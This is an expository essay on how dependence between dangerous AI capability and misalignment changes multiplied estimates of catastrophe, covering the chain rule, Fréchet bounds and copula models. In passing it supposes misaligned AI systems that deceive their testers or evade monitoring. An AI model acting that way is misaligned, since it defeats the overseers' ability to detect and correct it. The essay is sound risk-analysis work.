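# How Dependence Between AI Capability and Misalignment Changes Estimates of Catastrophe

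## What is multiplied, and where does dependence enter?

People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often break it into steps, put a probability on each step and multiply. Two common steps are that somebody builds and uses an AI system powerful enough to do the damage, and that the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues ends its developers did not intend. Multiplying these two probabilities is correct if the second is the probability of misalignment *given* that the powerful system exists, or if the steps are statistically independent, meaning that neither changes the probability of the other. Otherwise the product is too high or too low, and the size of the error varies with the strength of the dependence between the steps.

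### Two events, four outcomes

Let C (dangerous capability) be the event that, within a stated period such as the years to 2070, developers build an AI system able to cause a catastrophe and someone uses it. Let M (misaligned goals) be the event that such a system would pursue goals its developers did not intend, in ways that matter for catastrophe. The marginal probability of each event, written c for C and m for M, is its probability regardless of whether the other occurs. The joint probability, P(C and M), is the probability that both occur. The conditional probability, P(M given C), is the probability of M if C occurs.

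The definition of M includes the word "would" because, if nobody ever builds a dangerously capable system, no actual system exists whose goals could be misaligned. M is instead a claim about methods: a system of that kind, built with the techniques developers then have, would turn out misaligned. M can therefore be true even if C never happens, just as a bridge design can be unsound even if nobody builds the bridge. With this reading, every possible future falls into exactly one of four cells. The numbers in the table are calculated for c = 0.52 and m = 0.40, assuming C and M are independent.

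| | M | not M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | P(C and M) = 0.208 | c − P(C and M) = 0.312 | c = 0.52 |
| not C | m − P(C and M) = 0.192 | 1 − c − m + P(C and M) = 0.288 | 1 − c = 0.48 |
| Total | m = 0.40 | 1 − m = 0.60 | 1 |

Once c and m are given, the top left cell determines the other three by subtraction. That cell therefore fully specifies the dependence between C and M. Its value must lie between the Fréchet bounds, which are the lowest and highest joint probabilities that the two marginals allow.

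*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the source of the pair c = 0.52, m = 0.40. Carlsmith assigns 65% to suitably powerful systems being feasible and 80% to strong incentives to build them, which multiply to 0.52, and 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones. These estimates match C and M only loosely, because feasibility and incentives don't guarantee that a system is in use, and the 40% concerns how hard alignment is rather than how any actual system turns out. Carlsmith also conditions the 40% on the two earlier steps, so his multiplication is valid. It becomes a problem only if a reader treats the 40% as a marginal probability. The second pair, c = m = 0.10, is invented to represent a forecaster who thinks both events unlikely.

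### The chain rule and the shortcut

A conditional probability is a share of one row of the table. P(M given C) is the top left cell divided by the total of the top row, or P(C and M) / c. Multiply both sides by c and the result is the chain rule:

P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M given C).

The rule is the definition of conditional probability rearranged, so it holds for any two events as long as c is above zero. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply it to a different pair, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a permanent loss following from it, and note that the step "requires no independence assumption". They rightly call it an accounting identity, since it supplies no estimate and proves nothing about causes.

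The shortcut is to multiply c by m. The product, called the independence value, equals the joint probability only if C and M are independent, that is, if P(M given C) = m. Learning that a dangerously capable system exists would then not change the probability of misalignment. Dependence is positive if the joint probability is above c × m and negative if it is below.

For the first pair, the independence value is 0.208. Suppose a forecaster who holds m = 0.40 would raise the probability of misalignment to 0.60 on learning that C had happened. The joint probability is then 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.312, which is 50% higher than the independence value. A similar revision has a larger proportional effect on the second pair, whose independence value is 0.01. A forecaster who would go from 0.10 to 0.50 on learning that C had happened should report 0.05, five times as much.

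Few people would write down c × m on purpose while believing the events to be linked. The mistake comes in through the way the figure for M arose. A marginal probability is a weighted average over the two rows of the table:

m = c × P(M given C) + (1 − c) × P(M given not C).

Someone who estimates how likely alignment is to fail without first supposing that C has happened is averaging over both rows. At c = 0.10, nine tenths of the weight in that average falls on futures in which nobody builds and uses a dangerous system. In some of those futures, progress stalled or governments tightly restricted developers, and the state of alignment methods there may be a poor guide to their state in the remaining tenth. The forecaster then multiplies the average by c. This mistake is hard to spot because the formula looks exactly like the chain rule, which requires the probability of failure given C.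 It is also easy to make when the two figures come from different sources, such as a survey on AI timelines and an essay on alignment.

The relative risk of misalignment, P(M given C) divided by P(M given not C), is a convenient measure of what the slip costs. Write r for it; under independence r = 1. Substituting it into the average above gives

P(C and M) = c × m × r / (1 − c + c × r).

If misalignment is twice as likely with C as without it, the joint probability is 0.274 for the first pair, about 1.3 times the independence value, and 0.018 for the second, about 1.8 times. The same relative risk raises the joint probability by a larger factor when C is improbable, because m then mostly reflects how likely misalignment is without C.

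Evidence from existing systems can push a figure even further in that direction. An estimate of misalignment based on tests of models too weak to cause a catastrophe describes only weak models, and resembles neither P(M given C) nor m. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. It adds that this judgement does not constrain what is plausible at higher levels of capability. Reading the verdict as a low value for m would be a mistake, especially since it is meant as a grade for the evidence and not as a probability.

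Carlsmith warns that even forecasters who mean to condition on earlier premises may treat the premises "as less correlated than they are", because it can be hard to imagine updating on the truth of the earlier ones. He gives a 40% probability that alignment is difficult, supposing both that powerful systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. In a shorter version of the argument, which supposes only feasibility, he gives 35%. Combined with his 80% for the incentives, these figures imply a probability of about 15% if the incentives are absent (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35). His reason is that without such incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. The 15% is imprecise, since replacing 35% with 36% would raise it to 20%. But he clearly does not regard his premises as independent, and we can see this in his figures only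 because he estimated the difficulty of alignment twice, under different suppositions.

### Where the link comes from

Dependence enters most directly through the effect of capability on a system's goals. Greater capability might raise P(M given C) by making those goals harder to check, or lower it by making the system better at understanding what people want.

Dependence can also run the other way, because C requires that someone *uses* the system, and developers who find signs of misalignment may hold it back. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, unless the system actively and successfully deceives its testers. To the extent that he is right, misalignment makes C less likely and the dependence is negative. Whether anyone uses a capable system also depends on factors outside the system, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) group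 into its deployment context, the resources available to it and the permissions people grant it. These factors can change for reasons unrelated to the model's goals.

The two events can also be dependent when neither influences the other, if a common cause changes the probability of both. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In a world where developers are racing, C and M each have probability 0.18, and in a calm world each has probability 0.02. Within either world the events are independent. A forecaster who doesn't know which world is real gives each event a marginal probability of 0.10. Multiplying these marginals gives 0.01, but the joint probability is the average of 0.0324 and 0.0004, or 0.0164. It is higher because learning that C occurred would raise the forecaster's probability of a race, and therefore of M.

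*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes a candidate for such a condition. Its main hypothesis on loss of control is that this kind of conflict makes people more likely to deploy misaligned or poorly controllable systems, and to give them risky powers where failures are difficult or costly to detect and correct. If so, conflict could raise both the chance that a misaligned system is in use and the harm it does. The hypothesis gives no number for the joint probability. It does show how a forecaster who studied capability and alignment carefully but separately could miss the link between them by not considering war.

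A policy that changes c can also change P(M given C). If a rule makes only careful developers stop, c might fall from 0.52 to 0.30 while P(M given C) rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The joint probability would then fall from 0.208 to 0.18, even though the remaining systems would be more likely to be misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki make the corresponding point about recovery from catastrophe and conclude that comparisons must consider both the joint risk and the conditional probability.

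### One system with both properties

C and M occur jointly only if the same system has both properties. If one laboratory has a powerful, well-behaved model and another has a weak, badly behaved one, neither model is both powerful and misaligned. The wording in the literature mostly reflects this requirement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates one of Carlsmith's claims as being about "capable, misaligned AI systems", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines propensities as how often and why systems use their own control-undermining capabilities against their developers' preferences.

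The two probabilities must refer to the same AI system, which is easy to forget when they are considered separately. If M means that some AI system somewhere is misaligned, its probability is close to 1, because there are many systems and many ways for them to misbehave. The product is then close to c, as if every dangerously capable system were certain to be misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require their two events to belong to the same trajectories. The probabilities must also refer to the same time, so a probability of capability by 2070 can't be multiplied by a probability that this year's models are misaligned.

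Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) meet the condition without using probabilities in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They score each AI model from 0 to 1 on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiply that model's three scores, reasoning that the risk requires all three together. The order of operations matters. If, ignoring monitoring, one model scores 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for motive, and another scores the reverse, each model's product is 0.09. Averaging across the models first gives 0.5 for each factor and a product of 0.25, which describes neither model. Huang and colleagues leave finer interactions between the factors for later work. Their scores are also not estimates of c or m, because passing half of a set of capability tests does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of being able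 to cause a catastrophe.

If developers build several dangerously capable systems, a forecaster has to decide whether M means that a given system is misaligned or that at least one is, and use that meaning throughout. Suppose there are ten systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is misaligned is 65%. If all ten systems come from one training method that either works for all of them or fails for all of them, that probability is still 10%.

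Even with a correct joint probability, estimating the probability of catastrophe takes further conditional steps. Uuk and colleagues define a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives, and point out that sufficient safety measures might still control it. Some routes to catastrophe also bypass M, such as deliberate misuse, where the system does what its user wants. Sienicki and Sienicki object for this reason to any universal product of risk factors, because a zero in one factor would make the whole risk zero. The objection is fair, and it means that P(C and M) can represent only the misalignment route.

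### Three things called correlation

Discussions of this subject use the word "correlation" for at least three different relations.

One kind of dependence is how far a single person would revise the probability of M on learning that C had happened. The chain rule requires this kind. Carlsmith's move from 35% to 40% is the same sort of revision, but in response to learning about incentives.

Another is the association between capability scores and misbehaviour scores across existing AI systems, with each model as one data point. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, reports a correlation of −0.44 between capability and its misalignment measure on 21 models, and +0.07 on 19 models added later. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no correlation between capability rank and misalignment rate among twelve language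 models that traded with one another. Neither result can go directly into the 2×2 table. If every developer used the same training method and it gave every model the same goals, whether weak or strong, there would be no association across models. But a forecaster who thought that method likely to prevail only in a race towards dangerous capability should still treat C and M as strongly dependent.

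Dependence can also describe the answers of different forecasters, where the unit is a person. Suppose an optimist answers 0.02 for both C and M, and a pessimist answers 0.50 for both. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet each forecaster may regard C and M as independent and consistently multiply the two probabilities. Agreement among forecasters also doesn't establish how AI models behave, because ten people who have read the same essay can give matching answers about models that none of them has tested.

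## How low or high can the joint probability be when dependence is unknown?

A forecaster who has values for c and m but no estimate of P(M given C) cannot use the chain rule to calculate the joint probability. The marginals c and m still rule out many values, because the cells in each row and column of the 2×2 table have to add up to the corresponding marginal probability.

### The bounds and their proof

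Write x for P(C and M). By subtraction, the other three cells are c − x, m − x and 1 − c − m + x. Each cell is a probability, so none can be negative, which gives four conditions:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≤ c, because c − x ≥ 0
- x ≤ m, because m − x ≥ 0
- x ≥ c + m − 1, because 1 − c − m + x ≥ 0

Combining them gives the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, c + m − 1) ≤ P(C and M) ≤ min(c, m).

Conversely, any x that meets the four conditions fills the table with non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and have the right totals, so it is a possible joint probability. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that both ends are attainable and no narrower range follows from c and m alone. The tables below show each end for c = 0.52 and m = 0.40, with independence for comparison.

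| Cell | Lowest joint probability | Independence | Highest joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and M | 0 | 0.208 | 0.40 |
| C and not M | 0.52 | 0.312 | 0.12 |
| M and not C | 0.40 | 0.192 | 0 |
| neither | 0.08 | 0.288 | 0.48 |

At the low end, M is true only in futures where nobody builds and uses a dangerously capable system. That could happen if developers always recognised unsound methods and held back. At the high end, M is true only in futures where such a system is in use, and P(M given C) is 0.40 / 0.52, or about 0.77. Both extremes are hard to believe, but both are consistent with the probabilities 0.52 and 0.40.

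Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds*, a post on an economics blog, gives the same proof as a picture. Each event is a stretch of a line from 0 to 1, as long as the event's probability. If a point on the line is picked at random, the joint probability is the chance that it lands in both stretches, which equals the length of their overlap. The overlap is longest when both stretches start at 0, where it is as long as the shorter stretch. It is shortest when the stretches are at opposite ends of the line. Even then, stretches of 0.5 and 0.7 overlap by 0.2, because their lengths add up to 1.2 and the line is only 1 long.

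### From coats and waistcoats to distributions

Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace the idea back to Charles Stanhope, who wrote on logic between 1800 and 1815 and designed a device much like this picture, in which a pane of red glass slid over a grey wooden slide. Augustus De Morgan stated the lower bound in words: if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some have both. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* dates De Morgan's treatment of such arguments to 1847. George Boole derived both bounds in 1854 and credited De Morgan with the lower one. Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, proved that no narrower bounds hold when only the marginals are known. Mueller and Pearl give this as one reason the bounds are named after him and not Boole.

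The bounds are named after Wassily Hoeffding as well as Fréchet because Hoeffding worked out the version for whole distributions around 1940. Most statisticians didn't see his papers because of the war and because they were printed in an obscure German university series, according to National Academies Press' *Wassily Hoeffding*, and others later rediscovered some of his results. In *Scale—Invariant Correlation Measures for Discontinuous Distributions*, an early paper reprinted in his collected works, Hoeffding (1994) said he was interested in the properties of two-dimensional distributions that don't depend on the scale of measurement. That suits capability and misalignment, which have no agreed scale.

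Suppose X is a capability score and Y a misalignment score. Let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, G(y) the probability that Y is at most y, and H(x, y) the probability of both. Applying the result for events to "X is at most x" and "Y is at most y" gives

max(0, F(x) + G(y) − 1) ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min(F(x), G(y)).

The same rule applies to the probability that both scores exceed their thresholds, with 1 − F(x) and 1 − G(y) in place of F(x) and G(y). If C and M each mean that a score exceeds its threshold, this is the rule from the 2×2 table.

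A single random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, can generate values of X and Y that reach either bound. For the upper bound, both scores take the same rank, so a U of 0.9 puts X and Y each at its 90th percentile. For the lower bound, Y takes the reverse rank, so a U of 0.9 puts X at its 90th percentile and Y at its 10th. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) uses these two constructions, each of which reaches its bound at every pair of thresholds at once. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) reserves the term "uniformly sharp" for this property, to distinguish it from the weaker case where each point on a bound may need a different joint distribution. A forecaster can therefore work out which form of dependence is worst without first deciding how much capability is dangerous. The next section covers copulas,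 which describe the forms of dependence between these two extremes.

### How far the product can be wrong

The independence value c × m is the smaller marginal times the larger one. The upper bound is the smaller marginal alone. Dividing the upper bound by the independence value leaves

min(c, m) / (c × m) = 1 / max(c, m).

The true joint probability can therefore exceed the product by a factor of at most 1/max(c, m). In the table below, the pair (0.95, 0.40) represents a forecaster who is nearly sure that dangerous capability is coming. The last column shows each end of the range divided by c.

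| c | m | Lowest | Independence value | Highest | Highest ÷ independence value | P(M given C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 0 to 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.37 to 0.42 |

In proportional terms, dependence matters most when both events are unlikely, and hardly at all once one of them is nearly certain. If c is 0.95, P(M given C) gets 95% of the weight in m, so the two cannot be far apart, and confusing them causes little error. If c and m are both 0.10, P(M given C) could be anything from 0 to 1. One likely event is enough to limit how far the joint probability can be understated, even if the other event is very unlikely. With c = 0.95 and m = 0.001, a forecaster who uses m in place of P(M given C) can understate the joint probability by about 5% at most.

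For two unlikely events, independence is close to the most optimistic assumption. If each has a probability of 0.10, independence gives a joint probability of 0.01, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. This asymmetry grows as the events become rarer. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, where the joint probability can range from 0 to 0.001. The upper limit is 500 times the 0.000002 that independence would give.

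In percentage points, the width of the range equals the smallest of c, m, 1 − c and 1 − m, so it is greatest when both marginals are 0.50 and the joint probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.50. Mueller and Pearl's plots also show the widest gap at the centre of the square of possible marginals and almost none near its edges. For the pair (0.52, 0.40), dependence can raise the joint probability to at most roughly twice the product, but the range covers 40 percentage points. For (0.10, 0.10), it covers only ten. The width in percentage points matters when multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its harm, while the factor matters when deciding whether a 1% risk is small enough to ignore.

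The bounds also limit what a forecaster can consistently say about correlation. Imagine scoring each possible future 1 or 0 for C and 1 or 0 for M. The correlation between the two scores is

(P(C and M) − c × m) / √(c(1 − c) × m(1 − m)),

and since the joint probability has a floor and a ceiling, so does the correlation. It can run from −0.85 to 0.78 for (0.52, 0.40), from −0.11 to 1 for (0.10, 0.10), and only from −0.28 to 0.19 for (0.95, 0.40). A forecaster who holds the last pair and claims a correlation of 0.5 between the events has contradicted herself, because the joint probability would have to be 0.43 and M has only 0.40 to give. Ferson and colleagues show how easily this goes wrong: with marginals of 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of −1 produces a joint probability of −0.124. (The latent correlation used in copula models is a different quantity and can take any value from −1 to 1.)

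### Knowing the direction of the dependence

Sometimes a forecaster can say which way the dependence runs without being able to say how strong it is. Ferson and colleagues credit this idea to Williamson (1989), and their example is a set of components with the same manufacturing and repair history, whose failures could only be positively dependent. The independence value then becomes one end of the range:

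- if the dependence is not negative, c × m ≤ P(C and M) ≤ min(c, m)
- if it is not positive, max(0, c + m − 1) ≤ P(C and M) ≤ c × m

When both probabilities are 0.10, ruling out positive dependence shrinks the range of the joint probability from 0–0.10 to 0–0.01. Ruling out negative dependence leaves 0.01–0.10, which is nine tenths of the original width, so a forecaster who expects positive dependence learns mainly that the joint probability is at least the product of the two. When the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.40, either assumption cuts the range roughly in half, to 0–0.208 or 0.208–0.40.

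Only the net direction of the dependence counts. A forecaster who expects developers both to race each other and to hold back systems that fail their tests needs a reason to think that one effect outweighs the other before dropping half of the range.

### When the marginals are themselves uncertain

Few people can defend c = 0.10 against c = 0.12, and many would rather give an interval. The bounds extend easily, because neither the lower nor the upper formula ever falls when c or m rises. If c lies between c₁ and c₂, and m between m₁ and m₂, then

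max(0, c₁ + m₁ − 1) ≤ P(C and M) ≤ min(c₂, m₂).

Suppose c and m each lie between 0.05 and 0.20. Under independence, the joint probability is between 0.0025 and 0.04. With no assumption about dependence, it is between 0 and 0.20, so the ceiling is five times higher. Ferson and colleagues work an example with much rarer events, one with a probability of 0.0015 to 0.0025 and the other of 0.00025 to 0.00035. Independence gives at most 0.000000875, and the Fréchet upper bound is 400 times that. An analyst who puts intervals on the marginals and then multiplies them leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty, and may not realize it.

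Intervals have a trap of their own, which Ferson and colleagues describe for any formula in which the same uncertain quantity appears more than once. The relative-risk formula from the previous section, c × m × r / (1 − c + c × r), contains c three times. Take m = 0.10, r = 2 and c between 0.05 and 0.20. Working out the top and bottom of the fraction separately and then dividing gives 0.0074 to 0.0444, which is too wide, because it lets c be 0.20 in one place and 0.05 in another. Rearranging the formula so that each quantity appears once,

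P(C and M) = m / (1 + (1/c − 1) / r),

gives the correct range, 0.0095 to 0.0333.

### Chains with more than two steps

Arguments for catastrophe often have more than two steps, all of which have to happen. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the bounds become

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n occur) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ.

The upper bound holds because the whole chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. The lower bound follows from the probability that the chain fails. The chain fails if at least one step fails, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities. This is Boole's inequality, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives for both unions and intersections, and it doesn't require independence. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) proves the general lower bound from it in the same way.

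If six steps each have a probability of 0.90, their product is 0.53, but the joint probability can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. If each step has a probability of 0.80, the product is 0.26 and the range is 0 to 0.80. The ratio of the upper bound to the product is one over the product of all the steps except the smallest, so it grows with each additional uncertain step. A long chain of moderately likely steps can therefore produce a reassuringly small number mostly because the steps are assumed to be independent.

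The joint probability can also reach its lower bound, which happens when the failures lie end to end along the line from 0 to 1. With six steps at 0.90, the failures cover 0.60 of the line, and every step succeeds in the remaining 0.40. With six steps at 0.80, the failures have a total length of 1.2, so they can cover the whole line, making the joint probability 0.

With three or more continuous scores, no single joint distribution reaches the lower bound at every combination of thresholds. Two scores can have exactly opposite rankings, but three can't all be opposite to one another, because if X and Z are both high when Y is low, X and Z are high together. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) credits Rüschendorf with showing that the bound is still attainable at each combination taken separately, and *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance*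 (2016) therefore calls it best possible at each point. A forecaster with one fixed list of events needs only this weaker property.

Combining the steps of a chain two at a time gives the correct bounds as long as each event appears only once. If an event appears on several branches, the bounds still contain the true probability but may be too wide. For example, if c = m = 0.10, the probability that C occurs either with M or without it is 0.10. Bounding "C and M" and "C and not M" separately gives 0 to 0.10 for each, and combining those bounds gives 0 to 0.20 for "one or the other", because the calculation does not account for C being the same event in both. This could easily happen in a risk model where dangerous capability leads to catastrophe through misalignment on one branch and deliberate misuse on another. Ferson and colleagues note that linear programming finds the narrowest bounds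 for any such combination of events, but that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

### At least one of several systems

If M means that at least one of several systems is misaligned, a different pair of bounds applies. For events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

the largest of p₁ to pₙ ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

If five systems each have a 5% chance of being misaligned, the probability that at least one is misaligned depends on how their misalignment is related. It is 5% if they are always misaligned together, 25% if no two are ever misaligned at once, and 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, if they are independent. Positive dependence between systems therefore lowers the probability of at least one misaligned system, whereas positive dependence between capability (C) and misalignment (M) raises their joint probability.

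The reversal occurs because the average number of misaligned systems is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 whatever the dependence. If the systems always fail together, all five are misaligned in one future in twenty, whereas if no two ever fail together, exactly one is misaligned in one future in four. The probability that at least one system is misaligned therefore ranges from 0.05 to 0.25. The independence value lies near the top of this range, so a forecaster who assumes independence can understate the probability by about a tenth but can overstate it by a factor of four and a half.

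The same problem can involve dependence between properties and dependence between systems. Suppose that each of five planned systems has a 10% chance of being dangerously capable and a 10% chance of being misaligned. If all of these events are independent, the chance that at least one system is both is 4.9%. If the two properties always occur together within a system but the systems are independent of one another, the chance is 41%. If, in addition, either all five systems have both properties or none does, it drops to 10%. Knowing that the risks are "correlated" is therefore not enough to tell whether an estimate is too high or too low without knowing which events are correlated.

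The probability that at least one of the five systems is misaligned does not show how likely they are to fail together. This matters if the systems are meant to check one another, so that disaster requires all five to be misaligned. If each has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the probability that all five are is about three in ten million under independence, but it could be as high as 5% if their failures are dependent.

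### Are bounds this wide any use?

The range of 0 to 0.10 is wide compared with the product, 0.01. Williamson concedes, in a passage that Ferson and colleagues quote, that such bounds can quickly become loose, but he takes the looseness as a warning about the danger of "assuming independence in order to obtain a unique value at the end." The sharpness of the bounds supports his warning, because for any narrower range, some joint distribution with the same c and m gives a joint probability outside it. Anyone who reports a narrower range or a single figure has therefore used something besides the marginals, and readers can't judge the result unless they know what it was.

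Even wide bounds can sometimes show whether the joint probability is above or below a given threshold. Mueller and Pearl imagine a medical trial in which 90% of patients die with the treatment and 90% die without it, so the average effect is zero. The share of patients who would die if treated but survive if untreated could still be anything from 0 to 10%, and no trial can observe that share directly, since no patient is both treated and untreated. They add that guaranteeing a share below 5% requires one of the two marginals to be below 5%. Likewise, the joint probability of C and M is guaranteed to be below 5% under every possible dependence only if c or m is below 5%. The lower bound can also be informative. A forecaster with c = 0.95 and m = 0.40 must put the joint probability at 35% or more, whatever she thinks about the link.

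The objection is right that the bounds do not distinguish likely values from unlikely ones, so a world with perfectly cautious developers counts as much as one with a mild common cause. Most forecasters know more than the bounds assume, and a decision that requires a single number requires a further assumption. Even a rough assumption can help a great deal. If a forecaster with c = m = 0.10 assumes that misalignment is at least as likely with C as without it, and at most three times as likely, the range shrinks from 0–0.10 to 0.01–0.025.

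Data on both properties together also narrow the range, even when they are incomplete. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* treats the case where some units have both measurements and the rest have only one. The fully measured part stays fixed, and the bounds apply only to the remainder. As an invented example, suppose an auditor knows that 40 of 100 AI models have a dangerous capability and 30 behave in misaligned ways. Without more information, the number with both properties is between 0 and 30. Now suppose 60 of the models have been tested for both properties, and 22 of these are capable, 18 are misaligned and 12 are both. Another 20 have been tested only for capability, and 8 of them are capable. The last 20 have been tested only for misalignment, and 5 of them are misaligned.

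By subtraction from the known totals, 7 of the models without a misalignment test must be misaligned, and 10 of those without a capability test must be capable. At most 7 of the models with only a capability test can have both properties, as can at most 5 of those with only a misalignment test. Across all the models, the number with both properties lies between 12 and 24. These counts cover existing models, so they do not give P(M given C) directly.

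## What does a copula model add to the bounds?

When c and m are both 0.10, the Fréchet bounds allow any joint probability from 0 to 0.10. To get a single figure, a forecaster has to specify how capability and misalignment depend on each other. The standard way to do this is with a copula, a function that takes the marginal probabilities and returns the joint probability. But most types of copula have a parameter for the strength of the dependence, and until the forecaster has a reason to choose a particular value, the copula excludes little or nothing that the bounds allow.

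### Sklar's theorem

Let X again be a capability score and Y a misalignment score, with marginal distributions F and G and joint distribution H. We write K for the copula, since C already stands for dangerous capability. K(u, v) is the joint distribution function of two random variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1, so K(u, 0) = K(0, v) = 0, K(u, 1) = u and K(1, v) = v.

Sklar's theorem, in words, is that every joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula that joins them, and that any marginals combined with any copula give a valid joint distribution. In symbols, for every H with marginals F and G there is a copula K such that

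H(x, y) = K(F(x), G(y)) for all x and y.

Abe Sklar published the result in French in 1959. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, translates the relevant theorems and points out that Sklar did not state, as modern textbooks do, that K is unique if F and G are continuous, although this follows from his theorems. Sklar instead remarked that a suitable copula exists "in general, in more than one way". That remark matters more for yes/no events, because their distributions are not continuous.

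The previous section already used three copulas without calling them copulas. Independence is K(u, v) = uv, the upper Fréchet bound is min(u, v), and the lower Fréchet bound is max(0, u + v − 1). Every other copula lies between the two bounds.

The theorem also works for ranks counted from the top. The probability that X exceeds x and Y exceeds y is K(1 − F(x), 1 − G(y)), for a copula K that describes those ranks. With C and M again standing for scores above their cut-offs, this becomes

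P(C and M) = K(c, m).

### Two yes/no events use one value of the copula

A copula is a surface over the unit square, but the 2×2 table uses only its height at the point (c, m). All copulas have the same heights along the edges of the square, and the heights at other interior points correspond to cut-offs the table doesn't use. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, points out that this single height captures all the dependence in the table, just as the top left cell did in the first section.

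For a forecaster who cares only about C and M, choosing a copula amounts to choosing a joint probability. Nasri and Rémillard (2023), in *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors*, call the choice of family "immaterial" for calculation in this case, because the parameter of any sufficiently flexible family can be adjusted to give the required joint probability. For example, when c = m = 0.10, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and a Clayton copula with a parameter of 0.435 (formulas below) both give a joint probability of 0.032. The two models then agree on all four cells of the table, so it is impossible to distinguish them by observing C and M alone.

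If the correlation in a Gaussian copula can vary freely from −1 to 1, K(0.10, 0.10) takes every value from 0 to 0.10, the same range as the bounds. The ordinary Clayton family covers only positive dependence, so it gives the upper part of that range, from 0.01 to 0.10.

A copula becomes useful when its parameter is estimated from separate evidence. If researchers measured capability and misalignment scores across many systems, they could estimate how closely the rankings agree, choose a copula with the same level of agreement, and calculate the joint probability at cut-offs that few or none of the measured systems had reached. This assumes that the association across existing systems is a guide to the association across possible futures, and that the copula has the right shape in the region where there are no data.

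### The threshold model

The usual way to connect scores with events is the threshold model, also called a latent variable model because the scores may be unobserved. Lenders have long used it for loans. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) describes the classic version, in which a company defaults if the value of its assets falls below that of its liabilities. Two companies tend to default together if their asset values tend to fall together. The probability that both default is the copula of their asset values, evaluated at their individual default probabilities.

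For AI the model takes four steps.

1. Give each possible future a capability score X for the most capable system in use, and a misalignment score Y for how far the goals of such a system would depart from what its developers intended.
2. Place the capability cut-off so that X exceeds it with probability c.
3. Place the misalignment cut-off so that Y exceeds it with probability m.
4. Choose a copula for the two scores, and evaluate it at (c, m).

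If both scores follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a marginal probability of 0.10 corresponds to a cut-off of 1.28, and 0.01 to a cut-off of 2.33. For the pair (0.52, 0.40), the cut-offs are −0.05 and 0.25. The units are arbitrary because rescaling either score also rescales its cut-off, which leaves the joint probability unchanged.

The scores can be correlated because a common cause affects both. For example, two normal scores have a correlation of 0.5 if each gets half its variance from a shared factor, such as how hard developers are racing, and the other half from independent influences. Once the shared factor is known, C and M are independent. Frey and McNeil show that nearly all the threshold models used in practice can be rewritten this way, as a mixture of conditions within which the events are independent. The example in the first section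 was a mixture with only two conditions, a racing world and a calm world. Its joint probability of 0.0164, with both marginals at 0.10, matches a Gaussian threshold model with a latent correlation of about 0.18.

### The Gaussian and Clayton formulas

The Gaussian copula is the one implicit in correlated normal scores. With latent correlation ρ,

K(c, m) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(c), Φ⁻¹(m); ρ).

Here Φ⁻¹(c) is the value that a standard normal score falls below with probability c, and Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal scores with correlation ρ both fall below the stated values. The events are about high scores, but the formula can use "below" because the normal distribution is symmetric. For example, the two scores are as likely to both fall below −1.28 as to both rise above 1.28. In general, Φ₂ has to be computed numerically.

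The Clayton copula has a formula that needs only a pocket calculator:

K(c, m) = (c⁻ᶿ + m⁻ᶿ − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ above 0.

Dependence grows with θ. As θ approaches 0 the formula approaches c × m, and as θ grows without limit it approaches min(c, m). At θ = 1 it reduces to 1 / (1/c + 1/m − 1), so for c = m = 0.10 the joint probability is 1/19, or 0.053.

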